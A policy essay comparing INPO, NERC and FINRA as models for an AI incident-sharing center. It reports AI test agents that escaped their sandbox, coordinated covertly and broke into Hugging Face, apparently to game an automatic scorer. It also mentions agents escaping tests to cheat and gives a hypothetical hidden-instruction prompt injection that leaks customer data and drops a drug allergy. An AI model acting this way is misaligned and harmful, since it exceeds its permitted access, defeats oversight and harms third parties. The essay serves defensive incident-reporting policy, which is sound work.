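Other industries have tried to copy the peer pressure without the regulator. American chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care program in 1988, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. The business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than nonmembers. At the time, the program had no effective way to punish members that broke their promises. Companies that fear the effects of one another's accidents have a reason to cooperate, but each may still hope that the others will do the expensive part.

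INPO can also miss serious problems, even with the NRC's backing. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant during the years when the corrosion was under way.

The public cannot check INPO's work, because its reports and grades are confidential. A watchdog group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued the NRC for copies of INPO reports that the agency held. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep them secret, since INPO had handed them over voluntarily and did not normally publish such material. Secrecy probably makes plant workers more candid with INPO's inspectors, but people who live near a plant graded 5 may never find out.

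To protect candor, NERC tries to keep its center's reports from its own enforcement staff, while INPO keeps its reports from the public but lets the NRC see many of them, including evaluation reports that inspectors can read at the plants. A utility that talks frankly to INPO is relying on the NRC to treat the report as background and to punish only what NRC inspectors can establish themselves.

### Why expulsion from FINRA ends a business

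FINRA oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms and the 630,000 people registered to work for them, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It is a self-regulatory organization, meaning an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, which is "not part of the government", according to its *2025 Industry Snapshot*.

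Under the Securities Exchange Act, a firm that trades securities for the public must, with narrow exceptions, belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only general one. A firm that FINRA expels therefore has to stop serving the public. A large brokerage would lose almost everything if it were expelled, whereas the large bank in the earlier example would have saved money.

FINRA's examiners can demand records and testimony, and anyone who refuses risks a ban from the industry. Firms must also report certain events without being asked, including serious violations they find in their own conduct. In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations, selected by risk, and worked on more than 6,500 others prompted by a specific cause. It referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

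FINRA rarely expels a firm, which is the strongest sanction it can impose on one. In 2025 it expelled one firm and suspended four, while barring 187 individuals and suspending 235. FINRA's *Key Statistics* lists 19 expulsions of firms over the previous five years. Individuals have more to fear, because a barred broker cannot move to another firm. NERC has no equivalent power over a utility's managers, and INPO's Pate could only complain that nobody in Philadelphia Electric's corporate offices had been held accountable.

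FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. Its operating budget assumes that it will collect no fines, and it can spend the money only for limited purposes such as investor education and better supervision systems. These are sensible rules for any body that can fine its members, since it would otherwise have a financial reason to find violations.

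A firm can appeal FINRA's sanctions to the SEC. The Utah brokerage Wilson-Davis did so in August 2025 after FINRA's internal appeals body upheld sanctions that included a $490,000 fine, according to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions October 2025* (2025). The SEC also examines FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules. Some brokerages have challenged the arrangement as unconstitutional.

FINRA does not separate information sharing from enforcement internally, as NERC does. A firm that reports its own violation is reporting to the body that may punish it, and its main protection is the hope of lenient treatment. FINRA has expanded a program for resolving potentially systemic problems informally, before they become formal cases. In 2026 it appeared open to an outside review's recommendations that could make it easier for firms to earn credit for cooperating, according to Law360's *FINRA Report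 Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*. A brokerage that only wants to warn others about a cyberattack can go to FS-ISAC, a separate organization that keeps regulators out of its members' channels.

### Is FINRA too close to the firms it polices?

FINRA brought 431 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 552 the year before and more than 1,300 in 2015, according to a law firm's count reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Total fines rose, but one $26 million fine against Robinhood Securities made up about a third of the total. Without it, fines would have fallen by 15%.

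Brian Rubin, a lawyer who worked on the count, gave InvestmentNews three explanations: the stock market has done well, there are fewer brokers, and FINRA now prefers to settle problems with firms before they reach enforcement. The first two can't account for much of the decline. The number of member firms has fallen by about a fifth from roughly 3,900 in 2015, while the number of cases has fallen by two thirds. A rising market should mean fewer unhappy customers, but investor complaints to FINRA rose from about 11,000 in 2023 to almost 12,000 in 2024. FINRA reported about 15,000 for 2025, though it may have counted those differently.

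That leaves the change in approach. Informal settlements may protect investors just as well if firms fix their problems, but outsiders have little way of checking whether they do. *FINRA settled actions for MSRB rule violations in 2026 so far down* (O'Donnell, 2026) quotes law professor Benjamin Edwards, who said it was hard to tell a statistical blip from the start of a "meeker, milder FINRA".

Executives at small firms have complained privately for years that FINRA targets them because they lack the money or influence to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). Two of the sanctions in FINRA's *News Releases & Statements* are consistent with this complaint, although they don't establish a general pattern. FINRA expelled a little-known firm, Reid & Rudiger, and barred its cofounders, but it fined UBS Financial Services $20 million and let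 it stay in business. Closing a company with many customers would also hurt those customers. The same difficulty would arise with a frontier lab whose models are used in hospitals and banks.

The securities industry may soon have more control over FINRA. The current board has 22 to 25 members, including ten from the industry and the chief executive, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). The rest represent the public. On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry members would outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026).

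The public majority came out of a scandal. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly and had let the dealers who made money there unduly influence how the market was regulated. The SEC ordered 14 reforms, including more independent members in the association's governance. FINRA argues that the danger has passed because its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that an industry majority would bring more expertise to the board. The sale did remove one conflict of interest, but FINRA's members still pay most of its costs and would still prefer lighter supervision.

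### How frontier labs compare

Frontier labs have the feature Rees thought most important to INPO. There are few of them, and a disaster at one could bring public anger and strict new laws on all of them. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so their chief executives could easily meet in one room and see each other's safety grades.

AI labs are in a much weaker position to inspect each other than nuclear utilities were. Utilities in the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies, and state regulators often let them recover the cost of safety work from their customers. An engineer from another utility could spend two weeks at Peach Bottom without threatening Philadelphia Electric's sales, but an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn things worth a great deal of money. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission urged the oil industry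 to create its own version of INPO, but recognized that competition and proprietary technology would make this harder than it had been for nuclear power. An AI center would probably need inspectors who do not work for any lab.

Inspectors also need a standard to inspect against. Utilities had decades of experience with grid failures before NERC's rules became law, and INPO's evaluators knew what a well-run control room looked like. AI labs can draw on similar experience for some of their work, such as guarding their computers against thieves. There is much less agreement about how best to detect a model that deceives its developers, and a binding standard written too early could lock in a method that doesn't work.

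The biggest gap is legal. No federal agency licenses frontier models, so a bad report from an AI center would not endanger a lab's permission to operate. Federal law also doesn't require labs to insure against the damage their models might do, so insurers have little leverage to demand inspection reports. A big customer or cloud provider could insist on seeing a center's evaluations before dealing with a lab, but the lab could look for a less demanding partner.

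If Congress wanted to give a center binding authority, it would have to choose what triggers a lab's duty to comply. NERC's standards apply based on equipment, which suits power lines because nobody can move them abroad, but a lab could avoid such a rule by training its models in another country. FINRA's rules apply to firms that do business with American customers, and a lab would find it much harder to give up those customers.

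| | NERC (electricity) | INPO (nuclear power) | FINRA (securities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of power** | Section 215 of the Federal Power Act | Peer pressure, an insurer and the NRC's licensing power | Securities Exchange Act |
| **Supervising or supporting agency** | FERC | NRC, which supports it indirectly | SEC |
| **What it can demand** | Compliance with standards, audits, incident reports within an hour | Plant visits and documents, by agreement | Records, testimony, examinations and reports of a firm's own violations |
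| **What happens to a member that refuses** | Daily fines until it complies | A low grade, then an appeal to its board, insurer and regulator | Fines, suspension or expulsion; bans for individuals |
| **Can a member leave?** | Only by giving up its part of the grid | Yes, but it may lose its insurance | Only by giving up its business with the public |
| **Protection for candid reports** | A wall between the E-ISAC and enforcement staff | Secrecy from the public, though the NRC can read reports | Leniency for cooperation; a separate center for cyber threats |
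| **What frontier labs lack** | A law that binds the owners of specified equipment | Compulsory insurance and a regulator that can halt operations | A license to operate that depends on membership |

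## What an AI center would collect and how it would pass it on

Any AI center, weak or strong, would depend on what its members report. A bank's report of a malicious invoice is short, works the same way in every other bank's mail filter, and is useless to criminals. Reports about AI usually lack at least one of those properties.

### What labs would have to report

Some reports would concern attacks on the labs themselves, such as the theft of a model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that make up the model. Weights represent billions of dollars of research, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the security company Irregular, the think tank RAND and others. The lab could share the thief's network addresses as easily as a bank could. Other labs would learn more from knowing where the lab kept the weights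 and which defense failed, but those details would also help the next thief.

An attacker can also poison training data by planting material that gives a model a hidden fault. To warn others, a lab would have to name the dataset, and labs often keep their training data secret. The warning also might not apply to other labs, because a file that damages one model may leave another unharmed. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) explains that such faults come from the interaction between the data and the training method.

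In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. It can do this without breaking in, by opening accounts and asking many questions, each of which may look like an ordinary customer's. A lab that wants to help others spot the pattern has to tell competitors about its customers, which raises privacy and antitrust problems.

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A software maker can usually patch a reported flaw, but Musser and colleagues pointed out that fixing a model may require expensive retraining, make the model worse at ordinary tasks, or be impossible. People who read a detailed warning about a jailbreak could therefore use it for months. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw, since wearing sunglasses is hardly an attack even though it can defeat a face recognition system.

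Outside researchers find many of these flaws. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) wrote that many researchers report nothing, or tell one developer but not the other companies with the same flaw. They proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report, in a standard format, to everyone affected by the flaw.

A lab may find through its own tests that a new model has a dangerous capability, such as helping someone plan a biological attack. Other labs would have no attack to block yet, but they would want to know because their next models may have the same capability. However, sharing the finding would show competitors how far the lab has progressed, and the best proof may be the dangerous instructions the model produced.

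Misbehavior by a lab's own model is probably the most awkward thing to report. Unlike a bank reporting a break-in as the victim, a lab reporting that its model cheated on a test and damaged someone else's computers may be admitting fault. The most useful evidence is often the record of the model's reasoning, which competitors could study. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers.

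Near misses leave no victim to complain, so outsiders learn of them only if the lab volunteers the information. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that they would be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes what happened when an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) probed a boundary and failed. Deciding which near misses matter is difficult because a lab may run tens of thousands of agents in one experiment, and a center that received every failed attempt could not read them all.

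### From a report to a warning

Suppose a lab discovers that an unusual style of question gets its model to explain how to make a toxin. The lab suspects the trick also works on its rivals' models, so it reports the trick to an AI center.

To report a jailbreak, a lab fills in a form with the model's version, the jailbreak's effect and how staff noticed it. The center gives the report a number, a color under the Traffic Light Protocol and a label for how dangerous the contents are. The lab should leave the working prompt off the form and give it separately to a few named analysts, because a database of working jailbreaks would be worth stealing. Gekker and colleagues advise protecting any such sharing system as a high-value target. A lab may also never file a report because its staff don't realize they have seen something worth reporting.

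Analysts then check the claim and rate their confidence in it. Any bank can test a suspicious file on a spare computer, but only the lab can give analysts access to an unreleased model. The model may also answer the same question differently each time, so one successful attempt is little evidence of how often the trick works. Checking these claims requires understanding both machine learning and computer security, and few people do.

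Next the analysts remove the lab's name and anything that would help someone make the toxin. FS-ISAC can hide one bank among thousands of members, but there are only a handful of frontier labs, so a description of the model could identify the one that reported. The analysts could make the description vaguer, but that would make it less useful. They could also wait until another lab reports something similar, but models change so fast that a flaw found today may not matter in a few months.

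The analysts use what remains to work out which other models are probably vulnerable and what their owners should do. Banks' analysts can find patterns across thousands of reports, but an AI center with a few large members would have far fewer.

A report could teach people how to misuse a model once the center distributes it. Other labs need the question itself to test their models, while a hospital that uses a chatbot only needs to know which setting to change. The center could write a version for each, but anyone who receives the detailed one could leak it. It would be safer for the center to test the question on each member's model and tell that member only whether it worked. Labs would have to give the center access to their models, and a lab whose model failed would still need to see something close to the original question to fix the problem.

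Finally, the center asks the recipients whether they tested their models and what they changed, and corrects any mistakes they found in the warning. A voluntary center cannot require them to answer. A fixed flaw may come back when a lab next retrains its model, so the center would have to ask more than once.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’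 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives dates for what its staff noticed, starting more than six weeks before the intrusion. The right-hand column in this table is hypothetical.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What a center could have told whom |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Other labs: check whether agents in your tests are leaving each other messages |
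| June 27 | Responders traced unusual network activity to ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Other labs: the behavior has appeared again, and a security team has confirmed it |
| July 5–6 | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software server, and OpenAI told its maker, JFrog, about a flaw | Other companies that let agents use this server: restrict their access until a fix arrives |
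| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, but OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible | Every lab: do you recognize these server names and accounts? |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence | Owners of other services that the agents had used: check these accounts |

The warnings in the first two rows would have been the most valuable, but the reports behind them were the least likely to reach a center. A center can pass on only what a member has understood. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response at OpenAI did not know about the message board and its significance, and the company now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A membership contract could, for example, require members to report whenever agents under test contact each other or reach the internet without permission. An engineer could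 follow that rule without knowing what the behavior meant. Other labs could have used the warning, since Anthropic has also reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks.

OpenAI's notice to JFrog was an ordinary software disclosure, but it could not prevent the intrusion because the agents reached the internet on July 8 through a different, previously unknown flaw. A warning about the agents' behavior might have helped more than a warning about either flaw, because it would have given a lab a reason to cut its agents off from the server entirely. OpenAI did this on July 20, a week after the intrusion had ended.

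A center could most plausibly have helped between July 16 and July 20. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to their own agents, and the next day they contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found an outside storage account that the agents had used and the name of an OpenAI server.

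If Hugging Face had sent those details to a center by July 16, OpenAI could have recognized them up to four days sooner. OpenAI might then have stopped the tests before July 19, when agents gained administrator control of part of its research infrastructure. But Hugging Face would have had to share evidence from a live investigation. It had hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Companies in that position tend to say as little as possible. A direct phone call with the right question would have worked just as well as a center.

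OpenAI announced its agents' role on July 21, so a center could have added detail but little to the basic news. OpenAI (2026) updated its announcement on July 28 to say that the agents had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services, and that it would keep notifying the services' owners directly. Meanwhile, AI executives were pressing the company for more information (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). A center could have given other labs a confidential account while OpenAI prepared its public one.

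The early account also needed correcting. In July, OpenAI described agents trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked. The difference matters to other labs because locking up the answers would not stop agents that were trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI also later found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A warning that left this out would have exaggerated the danger from the public product.

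METR's investigation is the nearest thing so far to a center checking a lab's report. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public. It also limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. METR said it mentioned every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

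METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its findings, but an AI center that needed the labs' consent for access would face the same pressure with every report.

### How experts ranked information sharing

Gekker and colleagues asked experts what would most improve AI security. Information and incident sharing ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The agenda recommends a dedicated organization, such as an ISAC for AI, as one way to share this information.

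The researchers first interviewed five of the thirty experts they had invited and listed about sixty possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met at a workshop, added ideas and rated each project's importance. The ranking uses the average of their scores. For cost-effectiveness, seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers searched for existing work on it. A project scored worse if it was difficult or others were already doing it.

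There were only fourteen raters, and replacing one or two of them could have changed the order, so the gap between second and fourth place means little. The researchers also have commercial interests. Irregular sells security testing to frontier labs, and the agenda discloses that it could profit from several recommendations, including those on testing and audits. The high rank of information sharing is less suspect, because information sharing is not an obvious source of income for Irregular. Half of the workshop's participants came from industry, which suggests that at least some of the people who would have to file the reports see a need for them.

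### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats to their models, capabilities that could cause serious harm, and vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks. These categories cover much of what an AI center would collect, but a report of a lab's own model misbehaving does not clearly fit any of them.

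Some evidence suggests that members use the arrangement. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Distillation is an easy subject to agree on because all three companies lose money to the same outsiders and none has to admit a mistake.

The Hugging Face intrusion was a harder test. OpenAI mentions working with Hugging Face, JFrog, the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research in its initial response, but not with the Forum, though it may have told the other members privately. Hugging Face had not signed the agreement, so it had no right to any warning that OpenAI gave the signatories. Gekker and colleagues also found gaps in the Forum's membership, depth on security and routines for sharing.

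### CISA's checklist

CISA offers a channel that is open to any company. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) comes with a checklist for reporting an incident or vulnerability by email. A company can fill in as much or as little as it likes. The main items are:

- what happened, how staff detected it and how confident they are
- the model's name, version, developer and training data, as far as the company knows them
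- the victims, the harm and any outside systems that the model could reach
- what the company has done to limit the damage
- who the attacker was and which methods they used
- the prompt used in an attack, with the model's response

The last item could teach misuse. CISA asks companies to use its separate vulnerability reporting system for attack methods that are not yet public or not widely known. The agency checks each report, removes names, adds what it knows from elsewhere and may pass the report to companies, other agencies or foreign partners, within the limits of the Traffic Light color the sender chose.

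Hugging Face could have filled in most of this form in July. OpenAI would have had more trouble in June, because its agents had misbehaved without an outside attacker. CISA's playbook excludes "AI safety topics", defined as risks to life, health, property or the environment, so it would not cover many reports of model misbehavior.

The legal protection is also narrow, because the 2015 sharing law covers information about AI only if it counts as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. The network address of a thief who steals model weights would normally qualify, but a lab's finding that its model can help design a pathogen probably would not.

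### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the only one of these channels designed around misbehaving agents. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat, Hugging Face and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance wrote the draft and published it for comment on August 4, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a neutral body that would collect confidential reports, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly, and publish tests and advice.

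Members would have to report when an AI system gets into someone else's computers without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence such as prompts and records of the agent's actions. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". An agent's attack on a real company would therefore be reportable even if the agent mistook the company for part of a test.

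Under the draft, a member would notify affected organizations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also mentions a 72-hour limit for notifying customers. If OpenAI had been a member and treated the June 27 alert as a reportable near miss, its confidential report would have been due on July 2, six days before its agents got back onto the internet.

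These promises go further than the contracts of FS-ISAC, Health-ISAC or IT-ISAC, which don't require members to report attacks. They would give SAFE the second grade of authority if it enforced them. But its sponsors want it to avoid blame and enforcement, and government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

SAFE's sponsors compare it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others about safety problems. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software controlling an agent could serve as its flight recorder. Flight recorders, however, are not part of NASA's program, which relies on what people choose to report. National Transportation Safety Board investigators can take an airliner's recorder after a crash without the airline's consent, a power SAFE would not have. Pilots who report to NASA can also avoid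 some federal penalties for unintentional violations, but SAFE offers companies no legal protection (a "safe harbor") from liability for what they disclose.

Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. The alliance has more than 120 members, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them when it launched (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). In September the alliance was moving under the Linux Foundation, with SAFE among its active projects (THE Journal, 2026, *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation*). Even if finished, SAFE would not require labs outside the alliance to report anything.

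## Sector subgroups and their place beside existing centers

An AI center could have members as different as OpenAI and a county hospital, and few reports would be useful to both. Centers with varied members often set up sector subgroups, standing groups for members that have something in common. An AI center could group its members by their place in the supply chain, by industry or by hazard, and its choice would affect which problems anyone noticed.

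### One flaw in a bank and a hospital

Suppose a frontier lab's model sometimes obeys invisible instructions in the documents it reads. A bank uses the model to answer email, and a thief sends the bank a message with invisible text that gets the model to reveal another customer's account details. A hospital uses the same model to summarize referral letters. One letter includes a paragraph that a clinic pasted from a supplement seller's website. The paragraph contains an invisible instruction to leave out warnings, which was meant for shopping chatbots, and the model obeys it and omits the patient's drug allergy from the summary.

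If the center groups members by supply chain, labs form one group, cloud operators another, and companies that deploy models a third. The bank and the hospital belong to the same group, so they will probably discover that they use the same model. But only the lab can retrain the model, and it would learn of the problem only if the center's staff told it. The deployers' group would also be enormous, and its members would need different advice, since a bank might have a hundred security engineers and a hospital two. Experts at a workshop run by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, concluded that gaps in resources between infrastructure operators greatly affect how they manage AI risks.

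Industry groups could give more practical advice. Banks would describe the thief's email to each other, and hospitals would remind each other to check summaries against the original letters. But the banks would see a fraud and the hospitals would see a clinical error, so neither group would learn that both had the same cause.

Hazard groups might cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (models acting against their developers' wishes). The bank's report would go to the cyber group. The hospital's report doesn't clearly belong anywhere, because nobody attacked the hospital and the model was only following instructions. But hazard groups are better at keeping dangerous details among a few people. A lab's report of a jailbreak that explains how to make a toxin could go to a dozen vetted biologists rather than to banks. A loss-of-control group would also have been a natural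 place to discuss agents that leave each other messages, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face intrusion.

A center could combine these designs. Labs and cloud operators would have supply chain groups, a few small hazard groups would handle the dangerous reports, and banks and hospitals would keep reporting to FS-ISAC and Health-ISAC. Those two centers would each send an analyst to the AI center. If every report named the model and its version, the analysts could match the fraud reported by the bank with the missing allergy reported by the hospital and ask the lab about both. This would work only if the bank and the hospital had marked their reports with a Traffic Light Protocol color that let the analysts share them.

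### IT-ISAC's special interest groups

IT-ISAC runs eight special interest groups, and between them they use all three principles.

| Basis | IT-ISAC groups |
|---|---|
| Place in the supply chain | Semiconductor; Data Center; Critical SaaS (online software that other companies depend on) |
| Industry served | Elections |
| Hazard or topic | AI; Insider Threat; Operational Technology (computers that run physical equipment); Security Intelligence |

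Some of the groups are selective. The semiconductor group admits only companies that design or make chips, write chip-design software, or build chipmaking machines. Election technology companies must apply to join theirs. A company's membership level also limits how many groups it can join. In an AI center with the same limit, a hospital on the cheapest plan might have to choose between a group that covers the AI model it uses and one that covers the attackers who target it.

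The AI group meets every other Wednesday, although an older IT-ISAC brochure lists it as monthly. It is for companies that are adopting AI or protecting themselves from AI threats. That description could include an AI lab, but it fits a bank better.

Food and agriculture companies also used to have a group within IT-ISAC. They shared information in online meetings and in a separate section of IT-ISAC's intelligence platform, according to its participation guide. Other members presumably couldn't see what they posted there, even when the same attackers targeted them. In May 2023 the group became a separate center, the Food and Ag-ISAC, according to Security Magazine's *IT-ISAC launches food and agriculture analysis center* (2023). IT-ISAC's brochure still lists it as an IT-ISAC community, so the two have stayed close.

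An AI center could start the same way. A few labs could form a group inside IT-ISAC, use its staff and membership agreement, and separate later if they had enough to share. This would be quicker than waiting for Homeland Security to finish its plan, and would cost much less if the group failed.

FS-ISAC's AI risk working group published guidance for financial firms in 2024. In February 2026, the Treasury Department began working with industry on managing AI cybersecurity risks in financial services, according to Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report* (2026). Both efforts concern banks as users of AI, so they would help with the bank's half of the example.

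None of this gives a subgroup power over its members. MS-ISAC members, for example, decide whether to join a working group and how much to do in it, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Working Groups*. A subgroup can set conditions for entry, which is at most the second grade of authority.

### Do the labs need a center of their own?

IT-ISAC opposes a new center mainly because it considers AI "just one of many tools in an attacker's arsenal". Attackers also use phishing and custom malware, and neither has its own center. A bank's security team has to rank all its threats, which is easier if one center covers them all. IT-ISAC also points out that the government can already give existing centers its intelligence on AI threats.

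IT-ISAC has a stake in this argument, since a new center could compete with it for members. The argument holds for AI-written phishing, but it is weaker when a lab's model is the target or a hospital's model fails without any attacker.

In *AI Integrity*, a study of how spies or insiders could secretly tamper with models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) reply that labs face attacks outside the traditional centers' focus, such as data poisoning, and that the law may not protect companies that share details of such attacks. They also read the Action Plan's center as one for infrastructure companies that use AI, not for the labs, though the plan's wording doesn't exclude labs.

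They propose these members:

- **Frontier labs:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI
- **Data center operators:** Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud
- **Government agencies:** the NSA, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence

Because Google appears twice, that makes only eight companies. The agencies would alert them to attacks in progress and tell them who was behind an attack and which unpublished software flaws threatened them. In return, the companies would share incident reports and new attack methods. A group this small could keep secrets more easily than FS-ISAC's thousands of members can. But a lab whose own agents had broken into another company might say very little with the FBI present.

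The list also leaves out the likely victims. Banerjee and Aarne open their study with a scenario set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of a popular AI coding agent. The agent then introduces subtle bugs into American software, which banks, defense contractors and government agencies use for nine months before the lab finds out. A bank might well notice the bugs first, but with no seat in the proposed center, it would have to tell FS-ISAC or CISA and hope the report reached the lab.

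The two sides disagree less than they seem to. IT-ISAC could open a group for data poisoning now, and the government could brief that group as easily as it could brief a new center. Banerjee and Aarne want Homeland Security to create legal protection for sharing information about such attacks, which would be just as useful to labs that met at IT-ISAC. The best remaining argument for a separate body is that labs may want to choose who hears about their weaknesses, and IT-ISAC's members include many other technology companies.

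### The government's councils

Each critical infrastructure sector has a sector risk management agency, a federal agency that leads efforts to protect it. Treasury has this role for finance, for example, and the Department of Energy has it for the power grid. CISA has it for eight of the sixteen sectors. The role is to coordinate, and any power an agency has to regulate comes from other laws.

These agencies had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors by January 2024. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in Homeland Security's guidance for the assessments, including on how to identify risks and judge their severity. Because the assessments were divided by industry, even thorough ones could have treated a flaw in a model used by both banks and hospitals as two different risks.

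For almost two decades, companies and agencies met through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Federal law normally requires advisory committees to meet in public, but CIPAC was exempt, so companies could describe their weaknesses in private. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, abolished it in March 2025. The oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until the legal protections returned, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

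On July 1, 2026, Homeland Security announced a replacement for CIPAC, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. It has councils for sectors, industries, regions and problems that cross sectors. Under CIPAC, companies organized and governed their own sector councils, according to CISA's *Charters and Membership*. Now sector agencies can recommend members, but CISA's director makes the final decision. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) identifies Nick Andersen, who worried about duplicate AI centers, as the acting director, so he now makes that decision.

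The industry councils could suit AI companies. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, wrote in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that cloud and data center companies did not fit neatly into the old system because they serve many sectors at once. CISA could probably convene a council of frontier labs without waiting for anyone to declare AI a sector. But such a council could only discuss threats and make recommendations. When Murray described the new system, CISA had not yet written many of its detailed rules.

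It is also unclear how safe companies will feel speaking openly in ANCHOR-CI. FDD's brief says ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections, but an analyst complained in WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* that the new system lacks liability protections. They may mean different protections. The founding notice exempts ANCHOR-CI from the open-meetings law, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. That exemption allows closed meetings, but it does not by itself protect a company from a lawsuit over what it admits in them.

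AI does not seem to be a priority for CISA, which is also absent from the AI task force. Geller (2026) reported in October, in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*, that the agency's plan mentions AI only briefly.

### What designation would change

In its August report, *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure. The report defines the sector broadly to include the labs, the data centers, the companies that design and make AI chips, and the platforms that deliver models to customers. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a narrower seventeenth sector, made up of AI data centers. Under that definition, a lab that rented all its computers might not count.

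Either group would have to overcome a precedent from 2024, when the Biden administration declined to make space or the bioeconomy (industries based on biotechnology) a sector. It rejected space partly because space systems were already so embedded in other sectors, and the bioeconomy because its risks were not unique enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation answers that AI has distinctive threats, such as the theft of model weights, and no existing regulator able to handle its risks. This argument is stronger for the labs, which are few and easy to identify, than for AI as a whole, which is at least as embedded in other sectors as space is.

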